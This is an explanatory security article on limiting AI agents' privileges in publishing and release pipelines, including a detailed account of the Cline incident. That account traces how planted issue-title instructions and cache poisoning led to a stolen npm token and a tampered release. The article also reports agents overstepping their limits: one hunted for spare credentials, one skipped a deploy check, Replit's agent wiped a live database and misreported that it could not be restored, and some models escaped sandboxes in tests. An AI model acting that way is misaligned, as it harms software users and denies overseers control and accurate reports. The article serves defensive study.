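# Security rules for AI agents in publishing pipelines: credentials, code execution and deployment rights

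## What an AI agent in a publishing pipeline can reach

A publishing pipeline is the chain of automated steps that takes a draft or a code change to the public, whether as a web page, a software package or a running service. These steps used to be ordinary programs that did the same thing on every run, but some are now AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool is any operation that the software lets the model call, such as searching an archive, saving a draft or running a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the pattern as a model calling tools in a loop. The model picks each action after reading the result of the last one, so nobody writes the sequence beforehand.

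An engineer can read an ordinary program and work out what it will do. An agent's actions are harder to predict, so it is safer to ask which files it can open, which services will accept its requests, and what it can change without anyone else's approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six national cyber security agencies, says that the privileges an organisation gives an agent directly determine how much risk the agent can introduce.

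### An article and a code change

A writer saves an article as a draft in a content management system, the software that stores a site's pages and serves them to readers. An editor corrects the draft, and someone with the right to publish changes its status to make it live. WordPress, the most widely used of these systems, runs more than 43% of all websites, according to The Next Web's *WordPress.com lets AI agents write, publish, and manage your site* (2026). The manual page *Roles and Capabilities* defines the roles a WordPress account can have. A Contributor can write posts but not publish them, an Author can publish their own, and an Editor can publish anyone's.

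Agents already work at every stage of the publishing pipeline. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes an internal tool at the newspaper that searches the archive, checks copy against the stylebook and analyses documents. Other outlets automate much more. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) cites a database that lists about 30 newsrooms built around AI. At one of them, the Italian site Redazione Zero, two agents gather the news each morning, the system picks and writes the stories, and separate AI verifiers check them and can block publication. The publisher, Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but does not approve stories before they are published.

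In March 2026, WordPress.com, a hosting service for WordPress sites, gave outside agents 19 new operations for handling posts, pages, comments, categories, tags and media. The Next Web reports that new posts start as drafts, that the agent has to describe each change and ask for confirmation, and that the limits of the user's role also apply to the agent. These defaults are sensible, but an owner can relax them. On Anthropic's *WordPress* page, users of the company's Claude models set up the connection and can choose an agent that asks before every change or one that "goes ahead on its own". The tools on that page include one that detaches a domain name from a site and others that save or delete domain forwarding. If the owner has left those tools switched on, an agent connected to edit image descriptions may be able to disconnect the whole site from its domain.

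A software project keeps its files and their history in a repository. To change the code, a programmer opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before it joins the main version. This starts a workflow, an automated job triggered by an event such as a new comment, a code change or a set time of day. The workflow copies the code onto a temporary machine, builds it and runs the tests. Once a maintainer has accepted the change, another workflow packages the software and uploads it to a package registry, a public store from which other people's computers download it, often automatically. Engineers call this automated building, testing and releasing CI/CD, short for continuous integration and continuous delivery.

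In June 2026 GitHub (2026), which hosts a large share of the world's repositories, opened a public preview of Agentic Workflows. These run coding agents inside its automation service, GitHub Actions, to sort incoming issues (bug reports and requests), work out why a build failed and update documentation. More than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026 began as an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Teams can also have an agent review other people's changes, or prepare a release by writing the notes and raising the version number.

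A false article misleads its readers, and there is a fair chance that one of them will complain, whereas a malicious package runs on the computers of everyone who installs it.

### One machine, many secrets

Most steps towards publication require a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets whoever holds it act on a service. A token is a string of characters that one program sends to another as proof of permission. The registry, for instance, accepts an upload with the right token, and in the simplest setup it cannot distinguish the maintainer's release job from a thief. Teams commonly give a workflow such a token in a configuration file or an environment variable, which is a named value that programs on the machine can look up.

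GitHub's *Under the hood*, an account of the security design of Agentic Workflows, explains that everything in an action runs by default in one trust domain. Secrets in environment variables and configuration files are therefore visible to every process on the machine, including any agent running there. GitHub regards this as a feature for conventional automation because it is fast and lets the parts work together freely. A build script that never looks for the upload token does no harm by running where the token is visible.

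GitHub warns that an agent with command-line access, if influenced by an attacker, can search configuration files, login keys, workflow logs and Linux's records of running processes. It can then send what it finds to a web address or encode it in a public comment for the attacker to collect. The obvious precaution is a sandbox, which limits the files, network addresses and system functions a program can reach. Simply adding an agent as a step in an existing workflow does not provide one.

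### Three powers

Three powers account for most of what can go wrong, and an agent in a publishing pipeline should by default have none of them.

First, an agent can read credentials stored in plain text. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which draws on the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, describes an agent that ran into an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking for help, it began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens that might work, any of which could have belonged to a different job.

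The second is arbitrary code execution, the ability to run any command or program rather than a fixed list of operations. Suppose a documentation agent opens a web page to check a link, and the page contains an instruction to download a script and run it. An agent with a command line can comply, but one whose only tools are "fetch a page" and "save a draft" cannot, however persuasive the instruction is. Owners also grant this power without noticing, because standing permission to run any Python or Node program, or a package manager's run commands, amounts to permission to run anything. Anthropic drops these permissions when a user switches on auto mode, a setting in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions.

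The third power is publishing or deploying on the agent's own authority. In a small example from the same log, a deploy command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips verification. If the target had been a public site, readers would have gotten the unchecked version immediately.

Refusing only one of these is seldom enough, because each can lead to the others. An owner might give an agent no publishing tool but leave it a command line on a machine where the registry token sits in an environment variable. The agent can then print the token with one command and use it to upload a package with another. If an attacker has copied the token, switching off the agent will not help, because the attacker can upload from any computer while the token remains valid. A broadly similar chain of steps, starting from an agent that sorted issues, ended in the unauthorised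 release of Cline, an AI coding assistant. Conversely, an agent that can edit the build script of a release workflow can in effect run code in that workflow, alongside the release credentials.

An agent without any credentials can still cause harm. GitHub points out that it could flood a project's maintainers with pointless issues and pull requests, or put objectionable links in them. The agent therefore also needs limits on what it may write and how much.

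### Least privilege

The general rule behind all this is least privilege, under which every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". It is one of eight design principles that Saltzer and Schroeder gave for protecting shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The paper still appears in university teaching, for example in Levchenko's slides for *CSE 127* (2017). Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the principle was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that when somebody misuses a privilege, there are fewer programs to investigate.

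A companion principle, fail-safe defaults, explains why the three powers should be off until someone makes a case for them. Designers can list either what a program may do or what it may not do, and both lists will contain mistakes. Mistakes in a list of permitted actions tend to block something legitimate, which users soon report, while mistakes in a list of forbidden actions let something through that nobody may ever notice in normal use.

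Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because the permissions an agent needs depend on a task that nobody knows about until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app, whose developer builds it for a fixed purpose and can declare in advance the permissions it needs. An agent told to "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" only needs permission to open that issue and write in one comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent should lose permission to write.

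This objection is strong for a general assistant but much weaker for a pipeline. A workflow that labels new issues does the same job every time it runs, and its owner knows what that job is before configuring it. In this respect, the workflow is closer to the phone app.

### The confused deputy

Least privilege concerns how much authority a program holds. A separate problem is whose purposes that authority serves. The standard example comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident about eleven years earlier at a company that sold computer time. Customers there used a compiler, a program that turns written code into something the machine can run. The operators gave the compiler permission to write files in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the company's billing file was in the same directory. The compiler also let customers name a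 file to receive debugging output. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, and the billing information was lost.

No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters", with authority from each and no way to keep them apart. It had used the company's permission to write the customer's file. This made it a confused deputy, a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its own authority on the outsider's behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and permits its use. The customer would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and had none for the billing records.

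An agent that sorts issues holds a token from the project's owner and reads text written by strangers. A stranger can write an issue that contains a plausible bug report along with a request to do something only the owner may do. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows an instruction planted in material it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the CV for interview.

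The code of Hardy's compiler always distinguished statistics from debugging output and lacked only a way to pass that distinction to the operating system. The agent is more vulnerable in one way, because a language model receives its owner's instructions and the stranger's text in one stream and predicts what comes next, with no built-in boundary between the two. David C therefore calls such models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely. Capabilities still help because an agent cannot use one it does not hold, but they do not stop it from misusing those it has.

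The remaining defence is to give the agent fewer privileges to misuse. David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Anyone on the internet can open an issue, so an agent that reads issues should have roughly a stranger's privileges. Taken literally, the rule would forbid even labelling issues, which strangers usually cannot do. An owner might reasonably allow labelling, because a wrong label is easy to remove, but should recognise that this is an exception to the rule.

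Confused deputies are also hard to detect afterwards. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a company's purchasing agent and uses the agent's broad access to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every action.

### Error, planted instructions and overreach

Prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions to steer the agent towards the outsider's goal, is only one way an agent can do harm. An agent can also make an honest mistake because it misunderstands something. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent picked the job with the most similar name, possibly someone else's, and tried to delete it. Sometimes an agent understands the goal but goes further in pursuing it than its user would have approved, as in the search for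 spare tokens and the skipped deployment check.

Anthropic also lists the possibility that a model pursues a goal of its own, though it says it does not currently see this in practice. For a pipeline's owner, the difference between this and overreach matters less than what the agent can access. Kahn recounts a 2026 incident in which more than 1,200 agents inside OpenAI communicated with one another to hack Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Whatever drove those agents, they needed network access and a way to use it.

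Most defences work better against some causes of harmful actions than others. A filter that looks for planted instructions will not catch an agent's own mistake. Clearer instructions may reduce mistakes and overreach but give little protection against an attacker who writes competing instructions. Permissions limit what an agent can do, whatever the cause. If the registry token is not on the machine, an agent cannot find it there, whether it is overreaching or following an attacker's instructions.

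An agent can still do harm with the permissions its owner has given it. One that can only save drafts may save a false one, by mistake or because a stranger prompted it to, and an editor in a hurry may publish it. But the restriction reduces the blast radius, which is everything that can be damaged if one component errs or is taken over. Without it, the agent could damage the live site, whereas with it, the agent can only produce a bad draft that somebody can delete before it is published.

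## How one issue-sorting agent led to an unauthorised software release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with about 5 million installations. The company of the same name publishes it as an extension for the code editor VS Code, a plugin for JetBrains editors, and a command-line program on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. On 17 February 2026, an outsider published a version of the command-line program without Cline's approval. The events that led to this release began eight weeks earlier, when Cline set up an agent to sort bug reports.

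### From a bug report to the release job

According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, the fullest account of the case, the company added the agent to its repository on 21 December 2025. Whenever somebody opened an issue, a workflow started Anthropic's Claude to analyse it and respond. The configuration allowed any GitHub user to trigger the workflow and gave the agent a shell, or command line. Cline later called this combination "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

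The workflow pasted each issue's title into the agent's instructions. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested this on his own copy of the repository and described the results in *Clinejection* (2026). He wrote titles telling the agent to install a supposed helper program before it continued sorting, and the agent did so in every attempt. Installing the program ran code that Khan had chosen, which the model could not inspect first.

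An intruder who got this far would have controlled a temporary machine with little of value on it. The agent's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues, but not change code. The only other secret Khan found directly exposed was Cline's API key for Claude. The publishing credentials were in a different workflow, which built the nightly releases. These were test versions that Cline published automatically at about 2 a.m. UTC.

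However, the two workflows shared a cache, which stores files from one job so that later jobs need not download or build them again. GitHub's *Dependency caching* explains that access to a cache depends on the branch (line of development) a workflow runs on, not on which workflow it is. The agent and the nightly release both ran on the main branch. Any workflow on that branch could write to the cache, even if its author had never set up caching, and the limits on the agent's GitHub token did not prevent this.

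The nightly job loaded its third-party packages from that cache. No job could overwrite a file already in it, but an intruder could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the old files, then save altered ones under the names the nightly job would look up. GitHub had unintentionally made this easier a month before Cline introduced the agent. Khan writes that since 20 November 2025, GitHub has discarded files as soon as a repository exceeds its storage limit, instead of once a day. The next nightly release would load the altered files and run the intruder's code with access to the publishing credentials.

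### Why a test-release token could publish to everyone

The nightly job held one token for npm and one for each of the two stores that carry the VS Code extension, Microsoft's VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX. On both stores, a token covers everything its publisher offers, and Cline released its test and production extensions under the same publisher identity. npm lets owners restrict a token to particular packages, but Cline released the test and production versions of its command-line program as a single package. Each of the job's tokens could therefore publish production releases as well as test versions.

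Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, and Khan noticed that the production workflow did not load anything from the cache. But someone who had stolen the token could bypass that workflow and upload to npm from any computer, because the approval step was part of Cline's own pipeline and npm did not require it.

### The report and the failed revocation

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 by email and through GitHub's private reporting system. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. He received only a ticket number in reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials. By then the flaw had been open for 50 days, 39 of them after Khan's first report.

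Cline replaced the tokens for the two extension stores, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the exposed one. The rules in npm's *About access tokens* suggest a reason, though Cline has not confirmed it. Tokens belong to individual users' accounts, and giving a token access to an organisation lets it manage settings and members but not publish packages. The organisation's page could therefore have been empty while a user's publishing token still worked.

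Another warning came on 10 February, when Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to have working npm and Open VSX credentials for Cline. He forwarded the information to the company, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token, audited all releases since 21 December and found none that were unauthorised. The audit was probably right, but it could only show that nobody had yet published anything with a stolen token. Cline needed to test a token to find out whether it still worked.

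### The release of 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0. It matched the previous release except for the version number and an extra installation step that put OpenClaw, another open-source AI agent, on the user's computer.

StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, flagged the release 14 minutes later. According to Likhith's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (2026), it stood out partly because it came from a user's account, while Cline's earlier releases had used a publishing method that needs no stored token. If so, Cline already had a safer method but had left the old one usable. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m., and the official advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), records that it marked 2.3.0 as deprecated at 11:30.

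StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads in those eight hours, which is close to the package's normal traffic. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes the security firm Socket's figure of around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. The intruder apparently did not have to lure anyone, because people and automated builds were already downloading whatever version was newest.

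The advisory rates the severity as low. Likhith considered it more serious, because OpenClaw can run commands and read the whole disk, and its background service keeps running after a user removes Cline. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs, quoted in The Hacker News, said that the extra step neither installed nor started this service. If Plate is right, most of Likhith's concern does not apply to this release. Still, the low rating reflects what the intruder chose to install. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* points out that the same step could have delivered a program that steals credentials.

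### How the intruder got in

Nobody disputes that the flaw existed, that Cline failed to revoke the npm token, or that someone used the token on 17 February. It is less certain how the intruder obtained it. Cline describes what an attacker "could" have done at each step, and SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. Khan's tests do not establish the method either, because he ran them only on his copy.

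Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly release jobs failed in an unusual way, which suggested to Khan that someone had planted files in the cache. He calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the intruder first got in that way.

In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) reports recovering a deleted issue, dated 28 January, from an archive of public GitHub activity. Its title contained a planted instruction much like the ones Khan had tested. Whoever opened the issue closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". This was 12 days before Khan published his findings, so the intruder must have learned of the method some other way. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test copy had been publicly visible until recently, and Bargury concludes that the intruder probably found the method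 there.

The planted issue came three days before the first suspicious failures, and both came before the anonymous email, so the intruder probably got in through the agent. Bargury's evidence ties one GitHub account to the planted issue, but it is an inference that the same person took the token and published version 2.3.0. He also thinks the intruder was a bug hunter demonstrating the flaw, because the release did so little harm and the same account had tried a different attack on a repository that another company had set up for such tests. That is plausible, but nobody has publicly identified the account's owner.

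### Which restriction would have been enough

Cline's agent had no publishing credential and no right to publish, but it could run arbitrary code, which was enough to gain both through the cache. An owner who had checked only the agent's own permissions would have missed the danger, because the publishing tokens were in another job that relied on the same cached files.

This route to the release of 17 February depended on seven conditions, and removing any one of them would have blocked it. The table also lists the harm or drawbacks that would have remained.

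| Weak link | Restriction that would have broken it | What would have remained |
|---|---|---|
| Any GitHub user could start the agent | Run it only for people with write access to the repository | Strangers' bug reports go unsorted |
| The agent could run any command | Allow only file reading and a few operations on issues | Wrong labels and misleading replies |
| The agent's job could write to the shared cache | Give jobs that outsiders can start read-only access to the cache | Theft of the key for Claude |
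| The nightly job loaded files from the cache | Use no cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials | Theft of the key for Claude, and slower releases |
| The test token could publish production versions | Publish test versions as a separate package with its own token | A malicious test version |
| The exposed token still worked after 9 February | Test the old token itself after revoking it | Misuse before the revocation |
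| npm accepted an upload on the strength of the token alone | Have the registry wait for a maintainer's approval | Tampering with the labels on existing versions |

Removing the agent's shell access would have been the best choice. It would have stopped the attack near the start with little loss to Cline, because an agent that sorts issues has no obvious need to run programs chosen by strangers. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and making the GitHub calls it needed. Restricting who could start the agent would have been just as effective but would have defeated its purpose of giving outsiders a quick first response.

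The later restrictions matter because an owner can get the earlier ones wrong. Khan also advised Cline to keep caches out of its release jobs, which would have protected the tokens if an intruder took over any other workflow. A separate package for test versions would have limited the damage to people who install those versions. Revoking the token properly would have prevented the release of 17 February, but if the suspicious failures do mark the theft, the intruder had already had about a week to use it.

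An approval step at the registry could have stopped the upload even though the token worked. npm now offers tokens that can submit a new version for review but not publish it. A maintainer has to approve the version with a second proof of identity before anyone can install it. A thief could still do some harm with such a token by attaching warnings to existing versions or changing which one npm labels as the latest.

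Two of Cline's existing restrictions held. The agent had read-only access to the repository, so an intruder could not use its token to add malicious code to the source. Cline later traced every change to the main branch since 21 December to a team member or a reviewed contribution. The JetBrains plugin had its own repository and publishing credentials, and the attack did not reach either. Both restrictions were in place before the attack and worked without anyone having to notice it, whereas the revocation depended on people acting correctly in a hurry.

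### What changed afterwards

Cline removed its issue-sorting agents and says that any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access. This is stricter than the case requires, since taken literally it would rule out even adding a label. The company also stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials, and it now publishes to npm only by the method that needs no stored token. After revoking a credential, staff must check the credential itself rather than rely on a management page. Cline also promised a formal process for handling reports of security flaws and has since published a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

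Other projects have had the same weakness. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, November 2026) describes a similar path from an issue-labelling agent to the npm package of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

In June 2026, GitHub announced a change for all users, *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), under which workflows that outsiders can trigger may still read the main branch's cache but no longer write to it. Opening an issue appears to count as such a trigger, so an agent set up like Cline's should no longer be able to plant files for a release job. But the rule depends on how a workflow starts, so scheduled jobs can still write to the cache even if they read text from strangers. The owner of an agent that sorts the day's issues every night would therefore still have to keep the release job away from that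 cache.

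## How often agents err, obey planted instructions or exceed their task

Khan's planted titles worked every time he tried them on his copy of Cline's repository. Current models obey planted instructions much less often. Whether an owner still has to enforce restrictions depends on how much less often, and on whether agents now also make fewer mistakes and exceed their task less often.

### A deletion during a freeze

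In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a service that writes and hosts software on a user's instructions. He had declared a freeze, forbidding the agent to change anything without his permission. According to his posts on X at the time, the agent then ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records of about 1,200 executives and roughly as many companies. The agent also reported that the data could not be recovered, but he tried the restore function and it worked.

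The agent later wrote that it had panicked. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes such explanations afterwards, largely from the conversation the user can already see. Deleting the data did not help with any part of the task, so the case looks more like an error than overreach.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied on X that the deletion should never have been possible. The agent had been working on the development version of the application but could reach the live database. Instead of relying on a more firmly worded freeze, Replit began to separate the two databases automatically, so that a similar mistake would damage only test data. It also promised a mode in which the agent could discuss a project without changing it.

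One deletion is not enough to estimate an error rate. An agent may also do damage because its instructions misdescribe the environment it is working in. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models got into the systems of real organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access to need a second look, so the results should not be read as a rate of four in 481 million.

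A publishing team could easily make the same mistake. It might tell an agent that it is editing the staging site, a private copy for testing, but give it a credential that also works on the live site.

### Planted instructions and repeated attempts

Developers publish most of their prompt injection figures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. They distinguish direct injections, which arrive in the user's own messages, from indirect ones, which arrive in web pages, files or tool output. An agent that sorts issues or checks links mostly faces indirect injections.

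*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. Its failure rate on indirect attacks, 2.87%, was almost 300 times its rate on direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier OpenAI model.

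Anthropic's figures are lower, but they come from different tests and are not directly comparable. The consultancy Digital Applied (2026) took them from the system card for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. Attacks on the model as a coding agent succeeded 0.41% of the time, down from 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. The attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker changed the text in response to earlier failures, and the testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

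An outsider who fails can usually try again. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance for each of the two rates, using the rate as *p*.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.41% | Chance of at least one success at 2.87% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 3% |
| 10 | 4% | 25% |
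| 100 | 34% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 98% | Almost 100% |

These figures are rough because real attempts are not independent. Repeating a text that the model has already refused may achieve nothing, while an attacker who learns from each refusal could succeed more often than the table indicates. A maintainer might notice a hundred strange issues in one afternoon, but the attacker can test in private. Anyone can copy an open-source repository together with its workflows, as Khan did, try different texts on the copy until one works, and send only that one to the real project.

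Filtering incoming text only partly protects an agent from planted instructions. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) planted instructions in repository files and gave the files to an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent obeyed in nine runs out of ten, and in five out of ten after Goel added a content filter. The model is old and the samples are tiny, so neither rate describes a current agent. But it is still hard to tell a planted instruction that fits the task from a legitimate one, as Goel points out.

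### Using more authority than the task needs

Agents can exceed their task even when no one is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured one form of this with 544 simulated tasks. In each task the agent had six tools, three ordinary and three with higher privileges, and any one of the six could do the job. For example, an agent could answer a question about a calendar by reading the calendar or by using a tool that can also open the user's email and files.

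The first call to each ordinary tool returned a temporary error, such as a failed connection, and a second call would have succeeded. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

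Errors from ordinary tools led to much of the use of powerful ones. GPT-5.2 began with a powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying a single ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. Publishing pipelines routinely produce this kind of error, because registries time out and tests fail when nothing is wrong. Seven of the eleven models also had their highest rate of powerful tool use on media tasks, the group closest to publishing.

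These models are no longer the newest, and agents may not overreach with simulated tools as they would with real ones. Anthropic also tests its models for a more serious kind of overreach, escaping from a sandbox. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the company found Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, less prone to this in controlled tests.

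The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. A hacking exercise invites such behaviour far more than editing documentation does, so this rate doesn't predict how often an agent in a publishing pipeline would overreach. But the incident shows that an agent may treat whatever it can reach as part of its task.

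### Whether an instruction can be the boundary

The easiest response is to tell the agent what not to do. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, running the same 544 tasks on eight models in October 2026. One version of the instructions told the agent to use the minimum permissions, avoid powerful tools unless it absolutely needed them, and retry at the same privilege level after a failure. Another version added a label to each tool showing its privilege level.

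The researchers also used a stricter count, recording any use of a powerful tool within five turns. Since an ordinary tool always worked on the second call, no task required a powerful one. These are the results for the five larger models:

| Model | No instruction | Least-privilege instruction | Instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
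| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

The instruction clearly helped four of the five models, but DeepSeek's rate rose, perhaps because the instruction also made it attempt more of the tasks. Claude's figures were low partly because it was cautious. Without the instruction, it completed only about a fifth of the tasks. In the rest, it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, which is a good way for an agent in a pipeline to fail.

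In one task, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. With no special instruction, it got an error from an ordinary publishing tool and went straight to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried each of the three ordinary tools once before using the same powerful tool. With both the instruction and the labels, it retried the first tool, which then worked. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels take little effort to add to enforcement but cannot replace it.

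Goel's experiment compares instructions with enforcement more directly, although it had only ten runs for each condition. The GPT-5.1 agent used a command line it did not need in four runs, and in none after Goel removed the command line from its list of tools. It read secrets from environment variables in all ten runs, and in none after he removed the secrets. Both zeros follow from the set-up, because the command line and the secrets were gone. Otherwise, ten clean runs would be weak evidence, since an agent that fails one time in four would complete ten runs without failing about once in eighteen tries. However, with the shorter list of tools, the agent completed six tasks out of ten instead of seven.

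An instruction changes how likely an agent is to do something, and the agent weighs it against everything else it reads, including error messages and strangers' requests. Instructions are therefore a reasonable way to describe the task and to prevent harm that is easy to undo, such as a wrong label. But if an agent publishes a package despite a clear instruction, thousands of computers may install it before anyone notices. A rule against publishing therefore needs a mechanism that works even when the agent ignores the instruction.

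Asking a person to approve each step is not a sufficient safeguard, since users of one coding agent approved 93% of its requests (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026, *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*).

Enforced limits also fail. A misconfigured network let the Claude models out of what was supposed to be a simulation, and Cline deleted the wrong token. But before starting an agent, an owner can check whether a network is closed or a token no longer works, and nothing a stranger later writes in an issue changes the result.

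### Would a better model make the limits unnecessary?

Recent models' progress is a serious argument against building a pipeline around distrust of the model. Anthropic's tests found fewer sandbox escapes with Mythos 5.2. Coding injections succeeded a fifth as often against Fable 5 as against Opus 4.8. Developers can also train for restraint directly. Yang and colleagues' method cut Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. If this progress continues, an agent may soon break its rules less often than a tired maintainer does. An owner might then reasonably object that restrictions take work to build and, as Goel found, can reduce the number of tasks agents complete.

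Reducing one kind of failure does not always reduce the others. In June Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company, but the model exceeded its task in 9 of AISI's 43 runs. When Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety-training method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

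Newer models are not always safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every injection test, but refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people install, which is the harm a release pipeline most needs to prevent. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity, so its result shows what the model attempts rather than what a customer would see.

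Low rates in tests may also occur because the model recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during behavioural audits and found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. Rates in real use could be higher than in tests, or about the same.

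An owner may also switch models. When Parkinson and colleagues gave no special instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in 1.5% of tasks, while Qwen3-30B-A3B, which can run on a laptop, did so in 63.4%. A team might well pick a small model like that for a routine job such as labelling issues. Permissions tend to stay in place when somebody switches models to save money, so if they were safe only because the first model behaved well, the switch removes that protection without anyone deciding to.

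OpenAI combines the training of its own models with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. The company has also said that tests it ran after the Hugging Face incident indicate that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it.

An owner can delegate more to a better-behaved agent within the limits. A model that rarely errs produces fewer bad drafts for editors to catch, and one that stops when an action is refused needs less supervision. The owner of a documentation site might let such an agent fix spelling in drafts or close duplicate issues without review, because somebody can reverse both. None of these rates justifies leaving a registry token where the agent can read it, since neither job needs one.

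## Listing what the agent needs and granting only that

An owner can withhold what an agent does not need only after working out what it does need. Two sets of guidance from 2026 cover this work. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published theirs in May. Microsoft followed in July with *Least privilege for AI agents*. Together they support a procedure of six steps:

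1. Name a person who answers for the agent, and write down what the agent is for.
2. Split the job into tasks, each with one kind of result, such as a summary, a label or a draft.
3. For each task, list what the agent reads, what it writes, and where.
4. Grant those permissions and refuse everything else.
5. Set a time at which each permission ends.
6. Review the list when the task, the tools or the model changes.

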